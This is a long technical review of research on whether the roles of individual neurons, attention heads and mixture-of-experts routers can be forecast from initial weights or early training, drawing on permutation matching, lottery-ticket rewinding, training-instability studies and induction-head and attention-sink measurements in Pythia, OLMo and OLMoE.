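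Sharma and colleagues tested reorderings computed during training. When they matched weights partway through training and averaged the networks at that same point, the method failed until about epoch 80 of 150 (an epoch is one pass through the data). But when they applied the reorderings to the finished networks instead, one computed at about epoch 10 worked nearly as well as one computed at the end. The weights at epoch 10 therefore already contained much of the information needed to align the finished networks. Activation matching found good reorderings earlier than weight matching did.

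The arrangement may settle even sooner. Sharma and colleagues copied both networks at various epochs and trained the copies with the data in a new order. From about epoch 5, the reordering of units that matched the original pair also worked for the copies, so the remaining randomness in training no longer disrupted it.

Epoch 10 is about 7% of the way through training, so matching at that point could be useful to someone who wants to monitor a particular unit. Whether the match would count as a forecast depends on what the unit already does by then. Sharma and colleagues measured barriers rather than the functions of individual neurons, so their results don't show this.

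The layers nearest the input could be matched earliest in training. The researchers built hybrid networks with lower-layer weights from early in training and final weights for the rest, matched their units, and tested the resulting reordering on the finished networks. The more layers they took from early in training, the later those weights had to come from for the reordering to work as well as the final one. The pairs of matched units in the lower layers also stopped changing sooner. This fits the earlier point that later layers depend on features the network has not yet built.

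Weight matching may start late because it depends on large weights. Deleting the smallest weights before matching did little harm to the reordering, but deleting weights at random made it worse. Early in training, the weights for features the network has not yet learned may be too small to stand out. Frankle and colleagues found a similar limit when they tried to find a good mask from weight sizes partway through training.

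### Moving a ticket's mask to another network

If matching finds real counterparts, a pruning mask from one network should be useful in another. A winning ticket's mask normally works only with the initial weights it came from. Using it with a new seed without reordering removes the wrong weights, much as averaging two networks whose neurons are in different orders combines the wrong neurons.

Sharma and colleagues found masks for network A by iterative magnitude pruning. They trained network B separately, reordered its units to match A's, reset its weights to their values at epoch 5, and applied A's masks. After retraining, B was as accurate as a full network while keeping as little as 6.8% of its weights, the share left after 12 rounds of removing a fifth of the remaining weights. B never reached that accuracy with the same masks when its units were not reordered. A's masks also allowed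 heavier pruning of B than masks made by removing B's own smallest weights in one step.

In *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested the idea again on more networks and datasets, and varied how far back they reset the weights. The mask removes 90% of the weights in each row of the table. The ResNet-20s trained for 200 epochs and the ResNet-50 for 80.

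| Network and data | Weights taken from | Original ticket | New seed, reordered mask | New seed, unchanged mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Initialization | 89.5% | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Epoch 25 | 91.4% | 90.0% | 88.8% |
| ResNet-20, 16 times as wide, CIFAR-100 | Initialization | 79.3% | 79.2% | 78.8% |
| ResNet-20, 16 times as wide, CIFAR-100 | Epoch 25 | 82.1% | 80.6% | 79.4% |
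| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Epoch 25 | 70.7% | 66.4% | 64.8% |

Reordering a mask from one fully trained network to match another helped most when the weights came from later in training. At initialization, it added only 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. There was little to gain at that stage because the original ticket was at most one percentage point better than the unchanged mask on a new seed.

On CIFAR-100, wider networks came closer to the original ticket. The gap stayed large on ImageNet, where Adnan and colleagues suspect their matching was inaccurate because it used only a small part of the training data. Their results support the explanation that masks fail to transfer because the units are in a different order, but reordering the units did not fully solve the problem.

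Most of these experiments matched two full networks only after both had finished training. In one extra test on the standard ResNet-20, Adnan and colleagues matched a finished network to a new one that had trained for only 5 of its 200 epochs, which is close to a forecaster's situation. With 90% of the weights removed, the pruned network reached 89.2% accuracy with the mask reordered at epoch 5, compared with 88.8% with the unchanged mask and 89.5% with matching at the end of training. With 95% removed, the figures were 87.4%, 87.3% and 88.3%. The gains over the unchanged mask from matching at epoch 5 are within the variation between runs, so they are weak evidence that early matching works. The test also did not measure whether each matched unit took its expected role.

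### Low barriers between networks whose units do not correspond

So far, a low barrier has served as a proxy for a true correspondence between units. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) showed in *Do We Really Need Permutations?* that the barrier can be low without such a correspondence. They trained very wide networks and averaged their weights without matching units. The averaged network was almost as accurate as the originals, and its accuracy stayed high even when they first shuffled one network's units at random.

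The reason is that very few units in these networks were active, and the active units in the two networks hardly overlapped. Suppose that position 1 holds an active neuron in A and an idle one in B, and position 2 the reverse. The averaged network then contains both active neurons side by side, each with its incoming and outgoing weights halved. Each contributes a quarter of what it did before, so the output is

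(output of A + output of B) / 4.

Dividing by four does not change which answer has the highest score, so the averaged network gives the same answers as the two networks voting together. With more layers, the signal shrinks further, and Ito and colleagues had to rescale the final scores to bring the loss barrier close to zero.

In such a pair, where two neurons share a position, one carries a feature and the other does nothing. Anyone who used the low barrier to predict which neuron would carry the feature would pick the wrong one every time. Matching also did not reliably reduce the barrier. For VGG-11 at 16 times the usual width, averaging lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points without matching and 7.0 with it. For ResNet-20 at 32 times the usual width, the drops were 2.7 and 5.1 points.

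This effect depends on strong weight decay. With weaker decay, Ito and colleagues found large barriers between unmatched networks. The effect also can't explain all the earlier results. In experiments by Ainsworth and colleagues and by Sharma and colleagues, averaging without matching did serious damage that matching largely repaired. The pairing in those networks was therefore better than an arbitrary one, although a pairing can be good enough for averaging without being correct for every unit.

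Sharma and colleagues tested this by adding a third network, C. If units have true counterparts, pairing A with C and C with B should give the same result as pairing A directly with B. The two routes gave dissimilar pairings. Widening the networks did not make the pairings agree more. It lowered the barrier for the indirect route, but that barrier remained much higher than with direct matching.

Some of the disagreement may not affect forecasts. In the modular addition network, many neurons shared each frequency, so matching a neuron to a different one in its group would not change the forecast of its frequency. Sharma and colleagues did not measure how much of the disagreement was of this kind. If much of it was not, two forecasters using different trained networks as guides could name different units in the same new network for the same role.

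## How far small disturbances change the outcome

Data order and numerical noise limit how well anyone can predict roles from initial weights. Suppose researchers train one initial network 100 times, with the data in a different order each time, and head 4 becomes the induction head in 60 of the runs. A forecaster who knows only the initial weights could do no better than to name head 4 every time, and would be right in 60% of runs. Researchers have mostly measured the effects of data order and numerical noise on whole networks, not on single units.

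### Copying a network partway through training

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each with a different data order and different random alterations of the images. They called the network stable from step k if the error barrier between the finished copies was below 2 percentage points.

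When they made the copies before any training, only one network was stable, the small recognizer of handwritten digits from the first lottery ticket experiments. In every other network, the error between the two copies rose to the level of random guessing. All of them became stable later:

| Network and data | Stable from | Share of training | Test error at that point | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
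| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% | about 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% | about 25% | 8.3% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% | 33% | 22% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% | 55% | 24% |

Copies made later have less training left, and that alone might explain why they stay close together. To test this, Frankle and colleagues trained late copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for a full-length run, and the barriers between them hardly changed.

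A stable network still has a lot to learn, as the error rates in the table show. At step 2,000, ResNet-20's weights were closer to their initial values than to their final ones. Two copies made at that step ended up more than half as far apart as the distance the network travels in training. They also disagreed on about as many test images as copies made at the start did. So a low barrier means that the copies reached the same region of good solutions, but their weights and predictions can still differ considerably.

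The units in such copies may mostly hold their positions, since Sharma and colleagues' reorderings still worked for copies made from about epoch 5.

### Why rewinding rescues lottery tickets

The same design helps explain why lottery tickets fail in larger networks when researchers reset the weights to their initial values. With 17% of its weights left, a ResNet-20 ticket reset this way was 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the full network. Copies of the ticket trained on different data orders also had a high barrier between them. When Frankle and colleagues rewound the weights to about step 500 instead, the barrier disappeared and the ticket nearly matched the full network's accuracy. ResNet-50 tickets became stable at epoch 5, long before the full network did.

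A likely explanation is that a mask keeps the weights that one particular solution needs. If the data order can still send the small network towards a different solution, the mask may have removed weights which that solution needs. By the rewinding point, training leads to a region of solutions that the mask suits, whatever the data order.

The experiments show that stability and accuracy occur together, but not that one causes the other. Still, other results fit the explanation. A lower learning rate or a longer warm-up (the initial period when the learning rate gradually rises) made ResNet-20 and VGG-16 tickets stable and accurate from their initial weights. Randomly pruned networks of the same size were neither stable nor accurate at any rewinding point, except in the case of the digit recognizer, whose random subnetworks were nearly stable but still less accurate.

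In larger networks, a forecaster who had both the initial weights and a mask from the finished network still could not recover the full network's performance without something that develops in the first few hundred or thousand training steps.

### Changing a single weight

Training on a different data order disturbs a network at every step. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, instead changed one initial weight of a ResNet-14 by the smallest amount the computer could represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313, and kept everything else the same. The altered network's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.2 percentage points after one pass through CIFAR-10 and by 10 points after three.

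Both networks ended at about 90% accuracy but made different mistakes. Over 100 runs, pairs of networks whose initial weights differed only by such a tiny change disagreed on 10.6% of test images, compared with 10.7% for pairs with completely different initial weights. Starting from almost the same weights therefore did not make the networks' answers noticeably more alike. But reordering a network's units does not change its answers, so this comparison cannot show whether any unit changed its role.

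Kwok and colleagues, who trained a network and an altered copy with identical noise, varied the timing and size of a single disturbance. They checked that undisturbed copies ended up exactly identical, and used two kinds of disturbance:

- an extra training step on a random batch, scaled to a chosen size
- random noise with the same distribution as the initial weights, also scaled.

In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, disturbing the weights by 0.01% of their initial scale at the very start of training led to large barriers. The kind of disturbance made little difference. Changing a single weight by a similarly small amount was enough, even though ordinary hardware noise causes a larger change than this. A run repeated from identical weights and data on ordinary settings will therefore probably reach a different solution.

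This extreme sensitivity is brief. The same disturbances led to much lower barriers when they came 0.5% of the way through training (after about 125 of 25,000 steps). Halfway through, only disturbances of about 10% of the initial scale left any barrier. The 3% figure from the copying experiment is higher because copies with different data orders keep receiving new disturbances until training ends.

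The paper calls this the "butterfly effect", but the disturbance did not grow as it would in a simple chaotic system. In such a system, small differences grow exponentially, so measuring the starting point more precisely lets a forecast reach further ahead. Here neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially, and disturbances of very different sizes led to nearly the same curves. A forecaster might therefore gain little from knowing the initial weights more precisely, unless they know them exactly.

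### Training settings and pretrained models

Kwok and colleagues also looked for settings that make training less sensitive to small disturbances. The most stable network was wider, with fewer layers and a similar number of weights. Because they changed width and depth together, the experiment doesn't show which helped. Extending the warm-up from 2% to 20% of training also helped. Combining both changes worked better than either alone, but disturbances at the start of training still caused barriers.

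Networks trained with Adam were more sensitive than those trained with ordinary gradient descent. This matters for language models because developers usually train them with Adam or a close relative. The effects of batch size and weight decay are unclear because the paper contradicts itself on both. According to the main text, for example, larger batches improve stability, but in the appendix they lead to higher barriers.

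Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a new task, was usually much more stable than training from random weights. Kwok and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Disturbances of up to 1% of the initial scale left barriers that rounded to 0.00. When the two datasets were swapped, the barriers were at most 0.01. But when fine-tuning started from a checkpoint only 0.24% of the way through the original training, the network behaved more like one that started with random weights.

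More pretraining did not always make models more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps. The 2-million-step checkpoint led to the highest barriers on two of five language tasks. OLMo-1B, a newer model fine-tuned on mathematical word problems, could also become less stable with more pretraining. A Vision Transformer, which is an image model, had barriers about ten times as high after an extra round of training as the same model without it. Kwok and colleagues suspect that long training can fit a model too closely to its original data and make it brittle when the task changes.

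### Whether the units swap roles

If a disturbance only changed the order of the neurons, reordering them would remove the barrier, just as swapping the neurons back repaired the averaged two-neuron network. Kwok and colleagues reordered the neurons with weight matching, but this did not lower the barriers. The same method does lower barriers between networks with different initial weights, so they think a better reordering is unlikely to have worked. The copies' internal activity also differed when compared using a measure that ignores the order of the neurons.

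This makes pure swapping an unlikely explanation, but it leaves several others. Each unit may have kept its general role and carried it out differently. Some units may have learned features that no unit in the other copy learned. Some may have swapped roles while others changed differently. A barrier measures the combined effect on the loss, so it cannot distinguish between these cases.

The paper's appendix has a more direct measure, the share of neurons that matching leaves in place. If matching pairs 28 of a layer's 32 neurons each with the neuron in the same position in the other copy, the share is 87.5%. In ResNet-20, this share tended to be lower when the barrier was higher, but only weakly. In the fine-tuned BERT and Vision Transformer models, matching left every unit in place.

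This does not show that every unit kept its role. Weight matching compares weights, and both copies started from the same ones. Any part of those weights that training leaves unchanged will make units in the same position look alike, even if they now do different jobs. This bias is probably strongest in fine-tuning, where the weights start out large and well organized and may not move far. A test of roles would have to measure what each unit does in both copies, which Kwok and colleagues did not do.

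### A test that existing models would allow

For attention heads, such a test would involve training several models with the same initial weights but different data orders, and checking whether the same head takes a given role in each. Without shared initial weights, agreement on head numbers should be no better than chance. In *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training*, Ha, Anik and colleagues (2026) trained video models from different seeds and looked for heads that learned to concentrate their attention on a few frames. In each of two runs of a model with 760 million weights, 8 of the 16 heads in the first block did so. Five head numbers were the same in both runs, close to the four expected by chance.

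*PolyPythias* (2025) expanded the Pythia family to ten seeds at each of five sizes. These seeds change the initial weights and the data order together, so Trott's comparison of previous-token heads across Pythia seeds could not separate the two influences. But the collection also includes three extra models meant to share the initial weights of Pythia 160M and differ only in data order. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) compared the earliest checkpoints and confirmed that the initial weights are the same.

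Researchers could therefore find the strongest induction head in each of these four models. Pythia 160M has 12 heads per layer, so if all four strongest heads were in the same layer, the probability that they were the same head by chance would be 1 in 1,728. Agreement would show that the initial weights largely determine which head becomes the strongest, although researchers would still have to learn how to predict that head from the weights. If the heads differed, no formula based on the initial weights alone could be reliable for this model.

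A second set of models was supposed to do the reverse, keeping the data order and changing the initial weights. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used both sets to study which kinds of text most influence a model during training, and found that data order may matter somewhat more than initial weights. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports that the original models in the second set share their initial weights too. If so, the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of initial weights, and researchers would need to train new models to measure how initial weights affect roles.

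### Why initial leads can still decide the winner

These results are compatible with the theory of competing features, despite an apparent conflict. He and colleagues describe the competition between frequencies in their modular addition network as "not chaotic" but predictable, and they prove that the best-aligned frequency wins under certain conditions. A small disturbance can still change the winner, but only if the competition is close.

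The modular addition network shows how often that might happen. Suppose a neuron's 11 frequencies start with equal magnitudes and random misalignments between 0° and 180°, and a disturbance changes the gap between the best-aligned frequency and the next by at most 0.1°. It can then change the winner only where the gap is smaller than that. The probability for one neuron is

1 − (1 − 0.1/180)¹¹ ≈ 0.6%.

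A forecast for any one neuron would therefore almost always hold. But about three of the 512 neurons would be at risk on average, and the chance that at least one is at risk is about 96%. The network could thus easily end up with a different arrangement even though the forecast was right for nearly every neuron.

In He and colleagues' theory, a change in one neuron also affects only that neuron at first, because the neurons develop independently while the weights are small. In an ordinary deep network, a change in one layer alters the inputs to every later layer and the error signals to every earlier one. A close race in an early layer can therefore affect many later races. But a network doesn't have to be very deep to be sensitive to small disturbances. Summers and Dinneen found that a single hidden layer was enough on CIFAR-10, while networks with no hidden layer were barely affected.

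The theory also assumes that every training step uses the complete set of sums. With smaller batches, each step favours some features by chance, and these random effects may outweigh a narrow initial lead. He and colleagues trained one network on only 75% of the sums. Several frequencies kept growing in each neuron while the network memorized its examples, and weight decay later removed the weaker ones. The leading frequency kept growing, but they did not report how often the initial weights correctly predicted which frequency would lead.

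An image classifier or language model also learns far more than 11 features, and the features in its later layers are not available at the start of training. Units in those layers may have no meaningful initial lead over each other, so small events during training could decide which one gets ahead.

Easy tasks seem to fall between these extremes. The digit recognizer was stable from its initial weights. When Summers and Dinneen trained a different network on the same digits, runs that differed by one tiny change disagreed on 0.30% of test images, compared with 0.54% for runs with new initial weights. On CIFAR-10 the two figures were almost equal, so the initial weights had a clearer effect on the easier task. In modular addition, Ding and colleagues' reruns from the same embeddings also showed that the starting point strongly influenced the outcome but did not fully determine it.

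Researchers could test this account directly by adding small amounts of batch noise to the modular addition network and counting how many neurons change frequency. If near-ties are the main cause, the neurons with the narrowest initial leads should change first. Forecasters could then mark those neurons as uncertain and still make reliable predictions for the rest.

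## Attention heads and experts in language models

Researchers can forecast when a language model will develop induction heads without knowing which heads they will be. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small models from scratch on a billion tokens of web text. They varied the batch size B, the number of passages in each training step, from 4 to 512. They also varied the context size C, the number of tokens in each passage, from 4 to 2,048. At each checkpoint they looked for the head that attended most strongly to the token it should copy. The number of training steps before this score began to climb was close to

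U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62).

With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens in each batch, the heads should appear after about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens, according to the formula. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps by 23%, and doubling the context size reduces it by 35%. Either change doubles the tokens in each step, so the model reads more text before the heads appear.

Model size had no significant effect. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.986 with the observed times in models of 50 million to 7 billion weights, including Pythia models. Pythia 1B trains on 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens at each step, so the formula puts the start of the climb near step 390, or 0.8 billion tokens. This fits Xu's measurements, in which the attention ratio of head 4 in layer 4 was still only 3.9 at step 512, and the model's best head had reached 125 by step 1,000.

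When Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of their configurations with two more seeds, the times at which induction heads formed hardly changed, so the initial weights seem to have little effect on timing. The text matters more. Models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never formed induction heads. In artificial text where 10% of tokens repeated an earlier token, the heads formed only if at least 30% of those repeats were followed by the same token as before.

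Theory also explains more about when a behaviour is learned than where. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* analyses a simplified two-layer model that learns to look up labels in a list. It proves that 19 numbers describe all the weights throughout training. Three of them form the induction head: one makes each label attend to the item before it, one finds the label whose item matches the query, and one copies that label to the output. These three always grow in the same order, and the total time before the induction head emerges increases with the square of the context length.

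Aoyama and colleagues found that with longer contexts, the behaviour appears after fewer training steps. They explain a similar conflict with results from another look-up task as a balance of two effects. A longer context makes the right token harder to find, but in natural text it also gives each training step more tokens and more repetitions. The second effect was stronger in their experiments. The theory cannot address which head will learn the behaviour, because its model has only one head per layer, and its all-zero starting weights would keep any additional heads in the same layer identical.

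In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) clamped selected parts of a model's internal activity throughout training to see what still formed. They identified three subcircuits whose interaction makes induction heads appear suddenly. A forecast based only on one head's weights would therefore miss part of the cause.

### Layers that can host a role

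A forecaster can also rule out some layers. Xu examined eight to ten training checkpoints each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Besides induction heads, Xu looked for attention sinks, which are heads that put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. Layers 0 and 1 contained no sinks at any checkpoint of any model. Xu suggests that a sink is useful only after earlier layers have mixed information from different positions.

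The layers where sinks first appeared varied from model to model, and sinks did not simply spread upwards from layer 2. In Pythia they first appeared in layers 6 to 8 and 10 to 14, and layers 2 and 3 never developed any. In OLMo they were most common in layers 3 to 5 at first, and in OLMoE they started in layers 7 to 10, 12 and 13. A forecaster could therefore exclude the bottom two layers with some confidence, but this rules out only 16 of Pythia 1B's 128 heads.

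Sinks also vary more in timing than induction heads do. In OLMo, the share of heads that were sinks jumped from 7% to 70% between neighbouring checkpoints at 117 billion and 264 billion tokens. In OLMoE, which Xu describes as trained on the same data, the share rose gradually.

### Two measures of a forming head

To find when individual heads developed their roles, Xu ran each checkpoint on 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. Each sequence contains a random token A followed by a random token B, and ends with a second A. The selectivity score is the usual ratio, applied to attention from the second A to the B, and the cutoff for induction heads is 50. Scores for other roles use the same calculation with a different target, such as the first token for sinks.

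The participation ratio measures how varied a head's output is. Xu collects the head's output at the second A in all 2,000 sequences and splits it into independent directions. If pᵢ is the share of the output's total squared size that lies in direction i, then

participation ratio = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

A head that always produces the same output scores 1, and a head whose output is spread evenly over four directions scores 4. If 70% of the output is in one direction and 10% is in each of three others, the score is about 2.6. Unlike selectivity, this score doesn't use a particular target.

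For head 4 of layer 4 in Pythia 1B, the two measures developed as follows:

| Tokens | Participation ratio | Induction selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 134 million | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 billion | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 billion | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 6.3 billion | 48.1 | 172 |
| 300 billion | 28.3 | 182 |

Neither measure shows anything notable in the earliest checkpoints. At 0.54 billion tokens the head's output had become much more varied, but the head still gave the token to be copied less attention than it would have if it had spread its attention evenly. Xu calls this a lead of about 12-fold in tokens, because selectivity first passed 50 at the 6.3-billion-token checkpoint. The true lead may be shorter, because this series has no checkpoint between 1.07 and 6.3 billion tokens, and the model's best head had already reached a selectivity of 125 at 2.1 billion. If that was head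 4, the lead was at most about fourfold.

The participation ratio was high at or before the time of crossing for all ten heads that ended up in the three models' induction circuits. But it also rose in sinks, two to four checkpoints before their attention pattern appeared, and in heads that became induction heads early and later lost the pattern. When Xu ranked heads by their participation ratio over all of training, sinks and general-purpose heads in the first two layers scored higher than the induction heads.

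*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) reports that the heads that later became sinks in Pythia 1B started with an average participation ratio of 2.1, almost the same as the future induction head's, and had already reached 10.5 by 0.54 billion tokens. A high ratio therefore shows that a head has begun to respond to differences between texts, but does not indicate which role it will take.

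### The first induction heads are not the final ones

Xu found about two-thirds of the final induction heads very early: after 6 billion tokens in Pythia (2% of training), 10 billion in OLMo (0.3%) and 41 billion in OLMoE (0.8%). (The fraction is only approximate for OLMoE, which finished with four such heads.) This sounds like a nearly complete early list, but the list also contained heads that later lost the role. Pythia shows how much difference that makes:

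| Head in Pythia 1B | Selectivity at 6.3 billion tokens | Selectivity at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 4 | 172 | 182 |
| Layer 7, head 1 | above 50 | above 50 |
| Layer 5, head 7 | 164 | about 50, no longer counted |
| Two other heads | above 50 | below 50 |
| Layer 7, head 0 | below 50 | 113 |

Five heads passed the test at 6.3 billion tokens and three passed at the end, with two heads in both sets. The early list had a recall of 2/3, because it included two of the three final heads, and a precision of 2/5, because two of its five heads still passed at the end. The Jaccard overlap, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, is 2/6, or 0.33.

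Five heads picked at random would include 0.12 of the three final heads on average, so the early list is far better than chance. It is still early detection rather than a forecast, because the two heads it got right already had the role. A forecast at that point would have had to include head 0 of layer 7, which did not yet pass the test, and exclude head 7 of layer 5, which was almost as selective as the model's best head.

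The overlap between the first and final sets was 0.33 in OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. It stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu varied the cutoff from 30 to 100, so heads near the cutoff do not explain the low overlap. In OLMo, every head in the first set was also in the final set, and the overlap was low only because other heads were added. OLMoE changed more. The selectivity of its top two heads at the first checkpoint fell from 165 to 3 and from 156 to 1, while that of another head rose from 25 to 165.

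Xu tested whether the declining heads still mattered by disabling them and measuring how often the model predicted B correctly. Disabling Pythia's three declining heads lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points at 6.3 billion tokens but had no effect at the end of training, when all three had become sinks. In OLMoE, disabling the head that had fallen from 156 to 1 still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. That head now attended to the earlier A instead of the B. Finding the earlier A is also a step in induction, so the head had taken on a different role in the circuit.

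A third OLMoE head was not selective for B at any checkpoint, but disabling it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points because it also found the earlier A. The selectivity score therefore misses some heads that induction needs. These effects are small in absolute terms, but the models got only 4 to 5% of the answers right at the end of training, and disabling random heads from the same layers lowered accuracy much less.

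Every head that became a sink remained one. The number of sinks grew from 7 when they first appeared to 63 at the end in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo, and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE. Predicting that the early sinks would remain sinks would have been right every time. However, random guesses would often have been right too, because 49% of Pythia's heads and 79% of OLMo's ended up as sinks. The early sinks made up only 11% of the final sinks in Pythia and 5% in OLMo.

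A head can be both an attention sink and an induction head. When Xu assigned each head in layer 4 of Pythia to its strongest class, all eight counted as sinks by the end of training, including head 4, the best induction head. Forecasters therefore cannot assume that each head has a single permanent role, and a list of heads to watch would need updating as training continues.

### Function and attention pattern can appear in either order

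These measurements mostly identify a head's role by where it attends. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery*, Xu tested whether heads start to matter to the model when they develop their attention pattern. Xu took the heads that had a role at the end of training, disabled them at earlier checkpoints, and compared the damage with that from disabling five random sets of the same number of heads.

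In OLMo after 2 billion tokens of training, the heads that later became attention sinks gave the first token only 0.6 times the baseline level of attention, but disabling them lowered the model's accuracy by 6.1 standard deviations more than disabling random heads did. In Pythia after 1 billion tokens, by contrast, the previous-token heads already had a selectivity of 74 for their target and a participation ratio of 32, but disabling them did no damage and improved the loss.

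The Pythia result is a reason for caution about using attention patterns as an early sign of a behaviour. The OLMo result shows that the future sinks were already useful, but they may have been doing something else at that point, as the declining induction heads were. The loss also barely distinguished them from the random heads, and five random sets are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. As a control, Xu disabled the future sinks in Pythia after one training step, when the network was essentially random, and found no special effect. Disabling them had no special effect at 0.5 billion tokens either, but they had become important by 2 billion.

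### Tracking heads by how precisely training sets their weights

A head's development is also visible in how sensitive the loss is to its weights. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, studied this in a small language model with two layers of eight heads. For one head at a time, they kept the rest of the network fixed and sampled many slightly different versions of the head's weights, favouring versions with low loss. They then calculated

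λ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled versions − loss of the original),

where n is the number of data samples and β controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. With their settings nβ was 30, so an average rise of 0.5 in the loss gives a coefficient of 15. A low value means that many nearby settings of the weights work about equally well, which suggests that the head does something simple. A high value suggests that its weights store more detail.

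The heads' curves started similar and diverged during training. Most of the clustering methods Wang and colleagues tried put the two induction heads in one group and the layer's other six heads in another. The induction heads finished with low coefficients. The heads with high coefficients had memorized many multigrams, which are common short sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps.

However, the clustering used curves from the whole of training, including the period after the roles had formed. To test whether it can forecast roles, researchers would have to cut the curves off before the induction heads appeared and check whether the groups were still correct. They might not be, because a head's early behaviour can be a poor guide to its eventual role. At step 8,500 of about 50,000, the future induction heads were helping to predict simple multigrams, and they took on their final role only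 later.

### Heads in models trained from different seeds

Wang and colleagues trained the same model with three more seeds. The induction heads were all in the second layer: heads 6 and 7 in one run, head 0 in another, head 6 in a third, and heads 1 and 3 in the fourth. The head numbers are arbitrary, but two runs produced two induction heads and two produced only one. Each run also had as many previous-token heads as induction heads. A forecaster would need to predict how many heads will take on a role as well as which ones. The groups of curves from the first run mostly fitted the other three, which suggests that heads with the same role develop similarly across seeds.

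Larger comparisons also find more regularity in timing than in location. Trott fitted one curve to the strongest previous-token head in each of the 36 Pythia models, with training step as the only predictor, and it explained 95% of the variation. Larger models formed these heads somewhat earlier and more steeply. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found similar trajectories in Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M for heads that may help distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words. *PolyPythias* found that performance and internal representations were mostly stable across seeds, with some exceptions, but none of these findings identifies which particular head will learn a behaviour.

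In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) asked whether each head in one model has a counterpart in another. They trained 26 model designs with 2 to 12 layers, using 50 different seeds for most designs. They recorded each head's attention over a set of prompts and found the most similar head in the same layer of each of the other models. They then averaged these similarities to get the head's stability.

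In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. Heads in the middle layers also differed most from the other heads in their layer. When Bali and colleagues let heads match across layers, most heads still matched best with one in the same layer or a neighbouring layer. In deeper layers, unstable heads tended to matter more to the model than stable heads in the same layer, so the most useful heads to forecast may also be the hardest.

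Heads that do different jobs can still score as similar on short prompts, so a stability of 0.70 does not mean that 70% of a head's function carries over. On a five-token prompt, a head that spreads its attention evenly over every token so far has a similarity of 0.68 to a head that always attends to the previous token. On 50 tokens, their similarity is 0.30. This effect probably accounts for part of the sharp drop in stability that Bali and colleagues found as prompts get longer. Their method also lets several heads in one model match the same head in another.

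Heads were substantially more stable when Bali and colleagues used AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step. Developers may therefore be able to make heads more reproducible without changing a model's design. But the study compared finished models, so it measured whether heads have counterparts in other models, not how early in training those counterparts could be found.

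### Routing to experts settles early

In mixture-of-experts models, an expert's role depends on which tokens the router sends to it. *OLMoE* (2024) measures how early these assignments settle in the model it introduces. The router chooses eight of 64 experts for each token. Router saturation is the share of the eight chosen at a checkpoint that are also chosen at the end of training. Random choices would give a saturation of 12.5% on average.

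Saturation reached up to about 60% after 1% of training and up to about 80% after 40%. Later layers settled sooner than earlier ones, and the first layer was particularly slow. After 1% of training, agreement had reached a little over half of the possible level beyond chance. *FLAME-MoE* (2025) found the same general pattern in other models, with a steep rise in the first few thousand steps and over 70% agreement in most layers by the midpoint of training.

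*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that repeating the training data made routing slightly more stable up to about 16 to 32 repeats, after which routing seemed to become less stable. Routing was also less stable in models with more experts, partly because the router had more experts to choose from.

These results concern early training, not the initial weights. The 1% checkpoint in OLMoE comes after 20 billion tokens, which gives a router plenty of time to learn. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) followed another model from initialization through about 94 billion tokens. It measured whether an expert responds more strongly to tokens for which the router scores it highly. This correlation rose early in training and then declined. After initialization, it stayed above the level researchers got by randomly reassigning the router's scores to different experts, so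 the match between a router and its experts develops during training.

The randomly initialised router might still give some experts an early advantage. It assigns tokens to experts from the first step, and each expert learns only from the tokens it receives, which could reinforce the first assignments. Researchers could test this by calculating router saturation for the untrained network and comparing it with chance. They would need a model with a saved initial checkpoint, since OLMoE's earliest public checkpoint comes after 5,000 steps.

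### No forecasts from random initial weights

No published study appears to have predicted from a language model's random initial weights which heads would take on a role, and then checked the prediction against the trained model. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) studies a different kind of prediction, reconstructing one head's internal activity from that of other heads in the same model at the same moment. This works well in trained models but hardly at all in untrained ones, where one head explains on average less than 5% of the variation in another. The similarities between heads therefore come from training.

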